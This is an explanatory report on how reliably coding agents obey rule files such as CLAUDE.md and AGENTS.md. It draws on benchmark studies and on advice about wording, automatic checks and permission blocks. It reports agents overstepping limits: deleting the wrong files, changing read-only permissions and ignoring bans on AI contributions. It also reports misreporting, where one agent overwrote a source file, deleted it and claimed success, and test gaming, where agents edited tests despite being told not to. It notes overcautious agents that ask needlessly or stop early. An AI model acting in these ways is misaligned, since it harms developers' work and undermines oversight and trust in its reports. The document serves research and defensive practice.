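A "deny" rule is firmer because it blocks a matching tool or command in every mode, including the one that bypasses permission checks, and a later message can't override it. A developer who denies the file-editing tools and the migration command throughout a release can type "please fix the invoice page" without accidentally lifting the freeze. The agent may still find another command with the same effect.

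## How often agents follow rule files in ordinary work

Few rules are enforced by a technical block, so most depend on the agent following the text. Studies differ widely on how often agents do this, partly because they count different things. One scores each instruction, another each item on a checklist, and another the finished patch (the set of code changes an agent hands over). In one benchmark, the best model met 86% of the individual requirements but finished only 28% of the tasks without breaking a requirement.

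### Rules checked against real commits

Voria and colleagues measured compliance in work that agents had already done in public projects. They took the rule files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had collected and paired them with commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. Developers edit rule files over time, so the team treated each version as a separate snapshot and matched it to the commits agents made while it was current. This produced 621 snapshots and 6,541 commits from 268 repositories.

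The commits come from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced AIDev with data up to 22 June 2025, and the version in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) ends on 30 July 2025. So the results probably describe agents from the first half of 2025, and vendors have since replaced the models behind them.

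To check thousands of rules, the team had to convert them from prose into programs. A language model first extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the snapshots. The team kept the 6,552 that were explicit, described a concrete action, and would leave evidence in the changed files or the commit itself.

For each of these instructions, a second model wrote ten candidate checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits. In each pair, one commit obeyed the instruction and the other broke it. For a rule that method names must use camelCase, one commit might add a method called getUser and the other get_user. The team accepted a script if it passed at least two of these tests and at least one other script largely agreed with it. This produced working checks for 4,123 instructions.

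The team ran each script only on commits that touched a relevant type of file, since a rule about Python names doesn't apply to a commit that changes only a configuration file. About half of the scripts had no such commit to run on. That left 2,053 instructions the team could check, or 13.8% of the original candidates.

Compliance here is scored per instruction, as the share of relevant commits that satisfied it. The mean score was 59.8%, but 54.4% of instructions scored 100%, 37.3% scored 0%, and only 8.3% fell in between.

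Scores also varied with the subject of the rule. The table leaves out some smaller categories.

| Category | Instructions checked | Mean compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Security | 18 | 58.6% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

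The only solid difference between categories is that agents followed rules about implementation details, such as coding style, more often than rules about testing. This held when the team dropped instructions with fewer than three relevant commits, and when it raised the cutoff to five. Development process rules, such as those about branches and commit messages, have the lowest score in the table, but only seven of them had five or more relevant commits. That is too few to confirm that agents follow them less often than other rules.

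Mean compliance was 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. The gap between Copilot and Claude Code also held up under the stricter tests, though the effect was small. Copilot's lead over Codex did not, because only 117 of the instructions were for Codex. The team didn't adjust for the kinds of rules each agent received, so Copilot may have had easier ones. Given that and the age of the data, the ranking is a poor reason to choose one agent over another.

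### What the commits can't show

The evidence for each instruction is thin. The median instruction had three relevant commits, and 26.3% had exactly one, so those could only score 0% or 100%. Small samples explain only part of the always-or-never pattern, because 86.2% of instructions with at least five relevant commits also scored exactly 0% or 100%.

Errors in the scripts are a bigger problem. One of the researchers read 94 accepted scripts and found that only 71.3% correctly implemented their instruction. The most common mistake was treating an example in the rule file as a requirement. If a file illustrates a naming convention with one name, such a script may require that exact name and fail every commit that uses another. Many scripts also overstate compliance, because 62.3% of them report it when a commit contains nothing relevant to check. The team filtered out most such commits but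 couldn't calculate the net effect of the two biases.

These errors could also produce some of the always-or-never pattern. A script that requires the wrong name will probably fail every commit, and one that looks for a violation in the wrong place will pass every commit. The stricter tests can't rule this out, because checking more commits doesn't correct the script. The pattern is probably partly real, but the exact shares of 54.4% and 37.3% deserve little weight.

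A high score also doesn't prove that the rule had any effect. Agents often write camelCase in JavaScript without being told to, and the team didn't compare the results with those of the same agents working without the rule. Low scores are ambiguous too, because the team knew which version of a file was in the repository but not what the harness had loaded. Some of the instructions that agents "never followed" may never have reached the model.

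For destructive commands, the main limitation is that a commit doesn't show whether the agent obeyed many of the rules. The team's example is "run the linter" (a linter is a program that checks code for likely mistakes), which is a clear instruction but can't be checked from the finished files. Build-and-run rules made up 8.8% of the explicit, actionable instructions but only 2.9% of those that could be checked from a commit.

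Most bans on destructive commands have the same problem. If the agent in the earlier example runs a migration on the production database, the table disappears but the repository doesn't change, so the next commit can look normal. "Never commit credentials" is an exception, because a breach puts the credentials in the repository. The 59.8% therefore doesn't measure how likely an agent is to obey an order not to delete something. Measuring that requires a record of the agent's actions, such as the log of requests to a test service that *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) used to detect breaches.

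### Scoring the whole run

Controlled benchmarks can record every command as well as the final files. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from late 2025 on 217 coding tasks in the Claude Code, Kilo and Droid harnesses. The team logged each model's complete input and output, and three language models judged the log against a yes-or-no checklist that averaged about 33 items per task.

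The headline figure is the share of individual checklist items that a model passed. Model averages ranged from 79.75% to 85.64%, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring highest. The items cover requirements from the system prompt, the user's request, the tool descriptions and stored memory as well as rule files, so a score of 85% doesn't mean that the model followed 85% of the rules in a CLAUDE.md file.

Ding and colleagues also measured how often a model passed every applicable item in a task. The rates ranged from only 9.66% to 28.11%. Failing one item fails the whole task, whether the item concerns a reply's format or a forbidden command, so these rates don't show how serious the breaches were.

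Telling the models what they had done wrong helped somewhat. The team took tasks that a model had partly failed, added the failed items to the request as explicit constraints, and ran the tasks again. The share of tasks with every item passed rose from 38.40% to 45.60% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 21.37% to 38.17% for ChatGLM-4.6. So even when a developer names the broken rules and asks for another attempt, the result may well break a rule.

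Those tasks contained no contradictory instructions. In a separate set of 32 tasks, each with one deliberate conflict, every model followed the user's request over the project's documentation at least two-thirds of the time. This matches the order of precedence that OpenAI writes into Codex, although the sample is small.

### Why 85% per rule can mean a breach in almost every session

Suppose the company in the earlier example has 20 rules in its file, all of which apply in every session, and its agent keeps each rule 85% of the time. If the rules succeed or fail independently, the chance of a session with no breach is 0.85 multiplied by itself 20 times:

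0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.039, or about 4%.

The agent would break three rules in an average session. Even at 99% per rule, about 18% of sessions would contain a breach.

The calculation assumes that each rule has the same chance of being followed in each session, independently of other rules and sessions. The always-or-never pattern contradicts this assumption. In the commits that Voria and colleagues studied, one result for a rule usually predicted the next. The average rate alone therefore doesn't determine how many sessions are free of breaches, as three invented cases show.

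| How the agent treats its 20 rules | Average compliance per rule | Sessions with no breach |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps each rule independently 85% of the time | 85% | About 4% |
| Always keeps 17 rules and never keeps the other 3 | 85% | 0% |
| Keeps all 20 rules in 85% of sessions and breaks all 20 in the rest | 85% | 85% |

*OctoBench* falls between these extremes. If failures were independent, 33 items per task and a pass rate of 85.64% would give a perfect result in about 0.6% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 got a perfect result in 28.11%. Some items didn't apply in every run, but even with only 20 items per task, the expected figure would be about 4.5%. Failures must therefore have been concentrated in some of the tasks, perhaps because those tasks were harder or because one mistake broke several requirements.

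If an agent always ignores the same three rules, a few test tasks will probably reveal which ones, and the developer can rewrite them or add a block. If any rule can fail at any time, the developer can rely much less on a successful test. In both cases, an average across all rules is the wrong figure for judging the risk of a dangerous action. The company needs to know how often the agent breaks the rule about production migrations, and it can infer very little about that from a good record on naming conventions.

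### Changes nobody asked for

An agent can also do damage without breaking any written rule, by doing more than the user requested. *SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this, built from 115 real repositories. The researchers gave agents small jobs, such as completing a function, deleting a file or testing existing code, then looked for side effects.

Results are counted per run of a task, and each run can be flagged separately for each type of misbehaviour. The main test had no project rule file, so the results show how well agents respect the implied limits of a request. Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenHands, smolagents and Agno were each tested with three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B), so the table gives their lowest and highest results. All these models date from 2025.

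| Share of runs in which the agent... | Claude Code | OpenHands | smolagents | Agno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rewrote a function's existing description while completing its code | 2.2% | 20.2–59.3% | 13.8–50.5% | 3.8–31.0% |
| deleted the wrong file during a file-management job | 12.0% | 8.5–17.0% | 8.0–24.0% | 3.5–12.0% |
| changed an unrelated file during a file-management job | 8.0% | 2.0–21.5% | 1.0–5.0% | 0–13.5% |
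| left behind an unrequested file after running or testing code | 79.0% | 14.5–78.0% | 5.5–41.0% | 2.5–37.0% |
| made unnecessary changes to the environment while running or testing code | 28.0% | 3.5–53.0% | 2.5–11.0% | 0.5–5.0% |

Many of these side effects are minor, such as a leftover test script, and some, such as a reworded description, may even be improvements. The environment row covers actions such as installing packages or changing the repository's Git state. Its figures are uncertain because a language model assigned the flags. The model agreed with human reviewers on 92.5% of a sample, but violations were so rare there that it could have reached this figure by flagging almost nothing. A standard statistic that corrects for chance agreement was about zero.

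The deletions are more serious, and most came from one kind of task. The team planted a file with broken imports in a folder and asked the agent to find and remove it. With GPT-5, smolagents deleted a file it should have kept in 92% of these runs, and OpenHands did so in 66%. When the request gave the exact path of the file to delete, neither agent deleted a wrong file with any of the three models. The agents apparently understood that they were allowed to delete one file but picked the wrong one, often without checking which imports were broken. A rule such as "don't delete files unless asked" wouldn't have prevented this, because the user had asked for a deletion.

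In another case, the user only wanted to run a function. The agent, smolagents with Gemini 2.5 Flash, overwrote one of the project's source files with dummy content to make the function run. It then deleted that file during cleanup and reported success.

Do and colleagues also tested whether adding 12 written rules to the prompt would help, using two of the agents with Gemini 2.5 Flash. One rule was to delete files only when clearly required. Unrequested deletions fell from 7.00% to 4.50% of runs in OpenHands but rose from 3.33% to 5.00% in smolagents. The average rate across all types of misbehaviour changed little, from 18.19% to 17.04% in OpenHands and from 12.77% to 13.02% in smolagents.

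Giving the agents narrower tools worked better. One such tool can replace the body of a single function but can't touch the rest of the file. A second model selected the tools and rules for each task. The average fell to 12.31% in OpenHands and 6.11% in smolagents. OpenHands may have improved less because it kept its ordinary file editor and shell, which let it bypass the new tools.

### Turning rules into automatic checks

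*ContextCov* tested a different remedy, which leaves the agent's tools unchanged and checks how the agent uses them. The system reads a rule file and uses language models to write a program for each rule it can check. For a rule about a command such as npm, it puts a small program of the same name where the shell will find it first. If the agent types a forbidden npm command, the substitute blocks it and prints the rule. Other programs check for forbidden code patterns or misplaced files.

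The experiment used 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, with GPT-5.2 as the coding model. A finished patch counted as compliant if it broke no rules. When the agent had only the text of the rules, 67.0% of its patches were compliant. With automatic checks and up to five rounds of correction, the share rose to 88.3%. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed each patch against the rules and sent comments back, only 50.3% were compliant.

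The 67.0% isn't comparable to the much lower whole-task scores in *OctoBench*. *ContextCov* scored only the rules it could turn into checks, about 66 per project, and most of these were irrelevant to any given patch. With text alone, the average patch had 0.62 violations. Counted per check, the same patches would have a compliance rate of about 99%.

The comparison also favours the automatic checks, because the programs that corrected the agent also marked its work. When the Claude reviewer did the marking, 50.3% of the patches from its own method were clean, against about 30% for each of the other two methods. People who reviewed a sample of the violations that the automatic checks had flagged in existing code agreed with 82.81% of them. The projects had no rule files of their own, so a language model wrote them from existing documentation and settings, and they may be tidier than the files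 developers write.

The tasks' own tests are a more neutral measure. Agents solved 57.3% of the tasks with the automatic checks and 53.0% with text alone, so the extra enforcement at least didn't hinder the work.

All the violations that remained under automatic checking were in the source code, and none involved a forbidden command or the structure of the project. This is encouraging for bans on commands, though the rules tested covered things like build tools and package managers, and no database was at risk. The system also applies vague rules strictly, so "use pnpm" blocks three other package managers throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. With a ban on production migrations, wrongly blocking a command would usually do much less harm than missing a violation.

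## Whether wording and emphasis make agents obey

When an agent breaks a rule, the easiest remedy is to rewrite the rule more forcefully. Developers share plenty of advice on how to do this, mostly without test results. Wording can make a large difference, but the best wording for one model can work poorly for another. The few experiments on capital letters and threats didn't involve coding agents.

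### What developers try

The advice on wording and emphasis is untested. In a typical example, a post on a site for programmers titled *You Wrote the Rule in CLAUDE.md. Claude Read It. Then Ignored It*, Craft considers "Don't push to production without my approval" too weak. Craft's stronger version is headed "HARD RULE — NO EXCEPTIONS" and lists the deployment commands by name. Before running one, the agent must print a line that begins "DEPLOYMENT PAUSE" and wait for the user to confirm. If the agent isn't sure whether a command is a deployment, it must treat it as one.

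Craft also recommends headers in capitals and a separate section that repeats the critical rules. The post doesn't compare the weak and strong versions, and it advertises a $27 pack of rules. The strong version changes several things at once, so even if it works better, the capitals may have no effect.

Inventive HQ, a website with guides for developers, suggests saving words like IMPORTANT for two or three rules, because no rule stands out if all of them are emphasized. Some developers number their hard rules or threaten the model with consequences. Others ask the agent to show that it has read the rules file, for instance by starting every reply with an agreed nickname. If the nickname disappears, they assume the rules have dropped out of the context.

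### One rule in four wordings

Tsuchida and colleagues tested the effect of wording on 86 programming tasks from 10 real projects that already had rule files. They added one rule as the last line of each file, requiring the agent to put the comment "# @tracked" directly below the opening line of every Python function it added or changed. They wrote this rule in four styles and ran each task three times per style with each of four pairings of harness and model, for 4,128 sessions in total.

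A session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment. The table shortens the rules and gives the average compliance rate across tasks. Claude Code ran the two Claude models, and the qwen-code harness ran the other two.

| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: "Add the comment to every function you add or change" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
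| With a reason: the same, "because our audit system uses it to find agents' work" | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| Conditional: "If you add or change a function, add the comment" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| "Never": "Never add or change a function without the comment" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

With Claude Opus 5, the conditional rule did significantly worse than the direct rule and the rule with a reason. The other differences, including the lower score for "never", could be due to chance. With Claude Sonnet 5, every difference between wordings was statistically significant, and the "never" rule did worst by a wide margin. Qwen3-Coder-Next almost never complied, so wording hardly mattered. The open-weight models ran only in qwen-code, so the experiment can't show whether the models or the harness caused their low scores.

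The team advises developers to avoid conditional phrasing, which scored below both the direct rule and the rule with a reason in all three pairings where wording mattered. They think a conditional rule is easier to overlook because the agent first has to judge whether its own action meets the condition. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but the advice is easy to follow. For example, a developer can change "If a command alters the production database, ask me first" to "Ask me before every command that alters the production database".

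The "never" rule in the experiment was a requirement phrased as a ban. To obey it, the agent had to work out what to add and then add it to every function. A ban such as "never run migrations on the production database" only requires the agent to leave out a command, and the experiment included no rule of that kind. The 17.3% for Sonnet 5 therefore doesn't show that the model ignores prohibitions, but it does suggest that developers should phrase requirements with "add" instead of "never … without".

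Tsuchida and colleagues list several other limits. They wrote only one sentence per style, and the sentences differed in length, so a gap between styles may come from the particular sentences used rather than the styles themselves. The rule concerned a harmless comment. They left out sessions in which the agent changed no Python function, which by their account raised the reported rates. The tasks came from only 10 projects, so they were less independent than the statistical tests assume.

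Adding the reason for a rule roughly tripled compliance with gpt-oss-120b but cut it by 22 points with Sonnet 5, so no single version suited both. This is a problem for teams whose members use different agents with one shared AGENTS.md.

### Giving reasons and saying what to do

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends explaining the reasons for instructions. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with the explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* repeats the advice for a newer model, which tends to perform better when it understands the intent behind a request.

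In the marker experiment, giving a reason helped one model, hurt another and made no clear difference to a third. Anthropic argues that Claude can generalize from an explanation, but the experiment had no unusual cases in which that would help. If the rule in the earlier example read "Never run migrations on production, because we can't restore the orders table", an agent might also hesitate before a bulk delete, which the rule doesn't mention. This is a good reason to include explanations, but the experiment doesn't show that they make agents obey the rule itself more often.

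Anthropic also recommends telling Claude what to do instead of what not to do, for example by replacing "don't use markdown" with "write in flowing paragraphs". Anthropic's *提示 Claude Sonnet 5*, the Chinese edition of a guide to that model, says that positive examples usually curb long-winded answers better than instructions about what to avoid. This is consistent with Sonnet 5's poor result with "never", although neither recommendation concerns dangerous commands. A ban on production migrations has no exact positive equivalent, but a developer can add a positive instruction to the ban, such as "Write the migration file and leave running it to me."

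Vendors give more support to specific wording than to any kind of emphasis. Anthropic says Claude follows specific, concise instructions more consistently, and recommends "Run npm test before committing" over "Test your changes". It publishes no figures for this, but the advice makes sense because a named command leaves less to interpret. Craft's list of deployment commands is therefore probably the most useful part of that rule.

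### When strong wording makes models overreact

Anthropic's advice on emphasis is not entirely consistent. Its guide to Claude Code recommends words such as "IMPORTANT" or "YOU MUST" to improve adherence. But *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did, so instructions written for models that used a tool too rarely may now make them use it too often. Anthropic suggests changing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when…" to "Use this tool when…".

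The two recommendations can both be right. The warning covers two older models and instructions to use a tool, and the company tells developers to retest such model-specific advice before applying it to other models. The company doesn't claim that a prohibition such as "never delete the database" works better in calmer wording. Some of the sample prompts in *Prompting best practices* still contain "MUST" and "NEVER" in capitals, but its sample rule for destructive actions has no such emphasis. That rule tells Claude to ask before taking actions that are hard to reverse and lists examples, such as dropping database tables and force-pushing.

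In July 2026, Anthropic reported removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The company had originally used strong guidance partly to prevent disasters such as deleted files, and it now leaves more to the model's judgment. But coding evaluations mainly test code quality, so this result doesn't show that developers can safely delete their bans on destructive commands. Anthropic also makes an exception for "highly important areas" when it advises against overly strict instructions.

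OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends keeping ALWAYS, NEVER and "must" for rules with no exceptions, including bans on actions that should never happen. For matters of judgment, such as when to search or ask a question, it recommends rules that explain how to decide. By this standard, NEVER would suit a ban on production migrations but not a preference for short functions.

Repeating rules can also make agents overreact. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns that repeating phrases such as "ask first" can make the model request approval for safe, expected actions, and it recommends stating each rule once. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests, agents with leaner system prompts scored roughly 10–15% higher and used 41–66% fewer tokens. These prompts differed in more than repetition, and OpenAI describes the scores as a measure of task performance, so the results don't show whether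 agents broke fewer rules. The results are still a reason to doubt Craft's advice to repeat critical rules.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions than earlier models, and also more sensitive to what it finds in files such as AGENTS.md. Unclear or conflicting guidance can make it stop early. OpenAI strongly recommends auditing these files and offers a prompt that makes the model quote the instruction that caused it to pause. Provencher's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* describes the same problem from experience with Codex. A developer whose previous agent acted without permission may have added strong "ask first" wording, and the new model may now stop where the developer would have let it continue.

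The newest guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, doesn't discuss capitals or absolute words. Its sample prompts mostly push the model to keep working, but they tell it to stop before irreversible or destructive actions.

An unnecessary question before a dangerous command usually does much less harm than a breach. But frequent questions are risky too. Anthropic observes that after about the tenth approval, users stop reviewing requests and are "just clicking through". A developer who puts forceful ask-first wording on every rule may therefore approve the production migration out of habit. Inventive HQ advises emphasizing only a few rules, and this risk is a better reason to do so than the untested idea that emphasis wears off.

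### Capitals, threats and required phrases

Capitals affect some models. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed only the letter case in exam and reading-comprehension questions. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the model's processing. When they put the text containing the answer in capitals and everything else in lower case, attention to that text rose by about two percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Its accuracy rose by 1.85 points, and some other models gained more.

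This result shouldn't be applied directly to rule files, because the capitals marked the correct answer, a hint that no rule file can offer. The effect also nearly vanished in the two text-only reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Their accuracy typically moved by less than half a point. Many current coding agents use reasoning models, including Claude Opus 5.5, whose thinking is always on. Dillitzer and colleagues also found that alternating capitals attracted the most attention but made answers worse, so drawing a model's attention to a rule may not help the model follow it. No one has tested whether capitals make coding agents more obedient, but this indirect evidence suggests that any benefit is small.

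Threats have even less support. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports significant positive effects in 5.2% of 3,390 responses and negative effects in about a third of the conditions. The improvements included longer answers and more formal language, neither of which means that a model obeyed a rule. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested politeness instead and concluded that it sometimes improves answers and sometimes makes them worse, and that the effect is hard to predict. Threats are untested as a way to make coding agents obey, and the existing results give little reason to expect them to work reliably.

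Urgent wording is also untested in this setting. Tsuchida and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Deaconu and colleagues on influence tactics in coding prompts, but as evidence about the code's correctness and security, not about whether agents obey rules. None of these experiments compared numbered hard rules with the same rules in ordinary bullets.

Requiring an agent to print a phrase before a risky act, such as Craft's "DEPLOYMENT PAUSE", also has no known controlled test. The phrase makes a pause easy for the user to notice and for a developer to find in the session log. But an agent that overlooks the rule won't print the phrase, and an agent can also print it and continue without waiting. An approval prompt in the harness avoids both problems.

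Asking the agent to show that it has read the file is also untested, but the marker experiment suggests its limits, since the "# @tracked" comment is a similar sign. Claude Code normally loads the rule file at the start of a session, yet Opus 5 left out at least one comment in more than a fifth of sessions even with the best wording. The file may therefore still be in the context when an agreed nickname is missing from a reply. An agent that uses the nickname has probably received the file but may still overlook the rule about migrations. OpenAI's prompt for quoting an instruction has a similar gap, because the model can quote only an instruction it has noticed.

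### Why a useless trick can seem to work

*Strongly misaligned priorities in Claude make it violate rules*, a user's 2025 complaint on Cursor's forum, describes an agent that kept running a command that reformats hundreds of files. The user had written numerous rules saying NEVER to do this, which the agent normally followed before it began breaking them. When the user asked why, the agent gave a long confession about "competing priority systems", but a model can produce a convincing explanation without access to the cause of its behaviour.

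Failures that come and go make it easy to credit whatever the developer changed last. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in one session out of five, at random. After a breach, the developer puts the rule in capitals, which has no effect at all. The chance that the next five sessions are clean is still

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or about one in three.

If a thousand developers try this, about 330 will see five clean sessions in a row. Those developers have a success to post about, while the others will probably try something else. Timing also makes the new wording look more effective than it is, because developers tend to rewrite a rule after an unusually bad spell, when the next sessions are likely to be better anyway.

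Developers also rarely change a rule's wording without changing something else. In Codex, an edit to AGENTS.md takes effect only in a new run, which begins without the long conversation that may have caused the problem. A reply to the Cursor complaint recommended starting new chats and turning off irrelevant rules. If a developer does this and also puts the rule in capitals, they can't tell which change led to a better result.

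To test a rule's wording fairly, a developer can run the same task many times in fresh sessions, changing only the wording and using a disposable database. The number of runs needed depends on how consistently the agent fails. If it breaks the rule in all five runs with the old wording and follows it in all five with the new, chance is an unlikely explanation. Such clear results may be common, because Voria and colleagues found that agents followed most rules either always or never. But to reliably detect a drop in the failure rate from 20% to 10%, the developer would need about 200 runs of each version.

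Rare breaches are harder still to rule out. If an agent keeps a rule in 60 test sessions out of 60, the true breach rate could still be as high as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the company in the earlier example would need about 3,000 sessions without a breach, which is far more work than blocking the migration command.

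## Rules that tell an agent to hold back

The "# @tracked" experiment didn't test whether agents obey rules that only require them to leave something out. In one 2026 benchmark, agents almost never obeyed rules of restraint, even when they had the text of the rules. In other tests, agents followed limits on what they may edit more often than rules about testing or reporting. The difference seems to depend on how much a rule requires an agent to give up. Agents can often leave one file alone, but they rarely give up a whole task that the user has requested.

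### Contribution rules in open-source projects

AI-written contributions have flooded open-source projects, and some projects now have rules about them. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested whether coding agents follow such rules. They sorted the policies of 102 communities into four main types of rule:

- Refuse: the project doesn't accept AI-written contributions.
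- Disclose: the contributor must state that AI helped.
- Verify: the contributor must run certain checks before submitting.
- Hand over: a human must do a particular step, such as opening the pull request.

The team chose 106 closed bug reports from 49 repositories and rebuilt each project as it stood before the fix. The agent had to fix the bug, commit the change and write a description for the pull request. Each run tested one rule. To comply with a ban, the agent had to decline the job and give the project's policy as its reason.

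The agents first worked unaided. In separate runs, the team added the rule's exact text to AGENTS.md, which reached the model in every harness tested. When an unaided run had broken a rule, the team also sent the agent one feedback message that named the clause and asked for a correction. The table gives the share of runs that complied, and its feedback rows include the runs that had complied unaided.

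| Type of rule and test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (in OpenCode) | GPT-5.3-Codex (in Codex) | GPT-5.5 (in Codex) | Sonnet 4.6 (in Claude Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuse, rule quoted | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Refuse, after feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Disclose, unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| Disclose, rule quoted | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| Disclose, after feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
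| Verify, unaided | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| Verify, rule quoted | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| Verify, after feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Hand over, unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hand over, after feedback | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the unaided runs occurred mostly because the model never saw the rules. When the harness didn't load the relevant policy file automatically, agents opened it in only 12 of 347 runs. In 242 of the 248 breaches in the unaided runs, the agent hadn't opened the policy. The successes in the unaided runs aren't good evidence of obedience either. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of runs because it tends to run checks anyway.

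Quoting the rule is a fairer test. With the ban in AGENTS.md, three agents still never refused, and GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs. Disclosure rose sharply for three of the four agents. Verification hardly changed, although the paper's abstract says quotes and reminders improve it. So at this stage, agents also failed to act on a rule that only required an extra step.

The contrast became much clearer after feedback. Every agent reached at least 90% on verification, and three reached at least 81% on disclosure. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on disclosure because it often named the wrong company as its maker. But when told that the project bans AI contributions and asked to withdraw their work, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7 of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none.

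Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions to extend their work but resist instructions to undo it. This fits the feedback results but doesn't explain why agents ignored the quoted ban, since they hadn't yet done any work to undo.

### What a refusal required

The samples are small. Most results for the first three rule types rest on 25 to 30 runs per agent, and those for handover on only 9 or 10. If an agent's true refusal rate were 11.6%, it would still have about a 2.5% chance of never refusing in 30 runs:

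(1 − 0.116)³⁰ ≈ 0.025.

At the usual 95% confidence level, 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 11.6%, and 0 out of 9 with a rate of up to 33.6%. The refusal rates are clearly low, but the test can't show that they are zero.

Complying with the ban also meant abandoning the user's entire request, which was for a bug fix. Nobody submitted anything to the projects, but the team counted the commits and the description as a submission, so an agent that prepared the fix and warned the user about the ban would still have failed. Many users would prefer to get the fix with a warning, because they could keep it in their own copy and decide whether to submit it.

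An order such as "don't touch the billing folder" asks much less of an agent than a ban on contributions does. The agent can usually finish most of the job without touching the folder, and it can tell the developer if the job requires a change there. The results on banned contributions are therefore a poor guide to how often agents break this kind of rule.

### Bans on one file or one action

Lim and Neo (2026) ran a closer test in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a second model write the user's messages and command results from that point on. The agent under test needed to edit one file for a new feature, but its edit failed with a read-only error.

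Without a written rule, agents tried to get around files' read-only protection in 87 to 94 of 100 runs, depending on the model. They typically changed the file's permissions and carried on, as if fixing an error. Read-only permissions are evidently weak protection when the agent's own account can change them. The researchers then added a rule, delivered as a CLAUDE.md would be, against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the protection entirely, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13 runs.

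This is strong evidence that a plain prohibition can work, even when it gets in the way of a feature the user wants. Zero breaches in 100 runs is still consistent with a true breach rate of up to about 3.6%, calculated as above. The test also used a simplified imitation of Claude Code, and no real files were at risk.

Written limits also helped in *Overeager Coding Agents*, where Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests such as tidying a folder. While tidying one folder, several agents deleted the only copy of a project's production credentials. In 76 pairs of scenarios, the prompts differed only in whether they included a paragraph stating what the user had authorized. Claude Code took an out-of-scope action in 0–3.9% of runs with the paragraph and 15.8–21.1% without it, depending on the model. But the team had chosen these scenarios by hand. In its larger benchmark,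 which also varied other features of the task, the effect for one model shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

Two benchmarks compared types of rule, and neither found that agents are generally weak at holding back. In the *ANCHOR* tests, Zhu and colleagues put the constraints in the developer's request. Average compliance was 66.6% for limits on what the agent could change and 68.7% for rules about security and dangerous operations, but 50.1% for workflow rules and 41.0% for rules about reporting. The security figure is based on only 49 constraints, compared with 518 for limits on changes. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) also report that failures concentrate on rules that demand action.

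Bans have an advantage in such comparisons because an agent can obey many of them by accident. A ban on force pushes is counted as obeyed in every session where the agent had no reason to force-push. To account for this, Huang and colleagues ran tasks without the rules to see what models did by default, then separately scored the rules that opposed those defaults. All 12 models did worse on those rules, but only by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points.

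*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* is also limited in what it can show, because agents rarely attempted anything forbidden. Dhuri defined certain requests to a test service as forbidden, including a destructive shortcut, and put a filter in front of the service to block and log them. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 3 of 45 runs without a rule file and 2 of 45 with one. These numbers are too small to tell whether the file helped. One hint that it did came from OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, which used an access token it had found in the project in all five runs without the file. In the five runs with the file, that token never reached the service.

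Agents are most likely to break "do not modify" rules when the rules block the only apparent way to succeed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time despite the instruction "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS".

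That figure includes cheating that didn't break the ban, such as writing code that recognized a test and returned the expected answer. But in a set based on real repositories, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. Making the tests read-only prevented those edits but not the other kinds of cheating. The models date from 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

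### Training that rewards finished tasks

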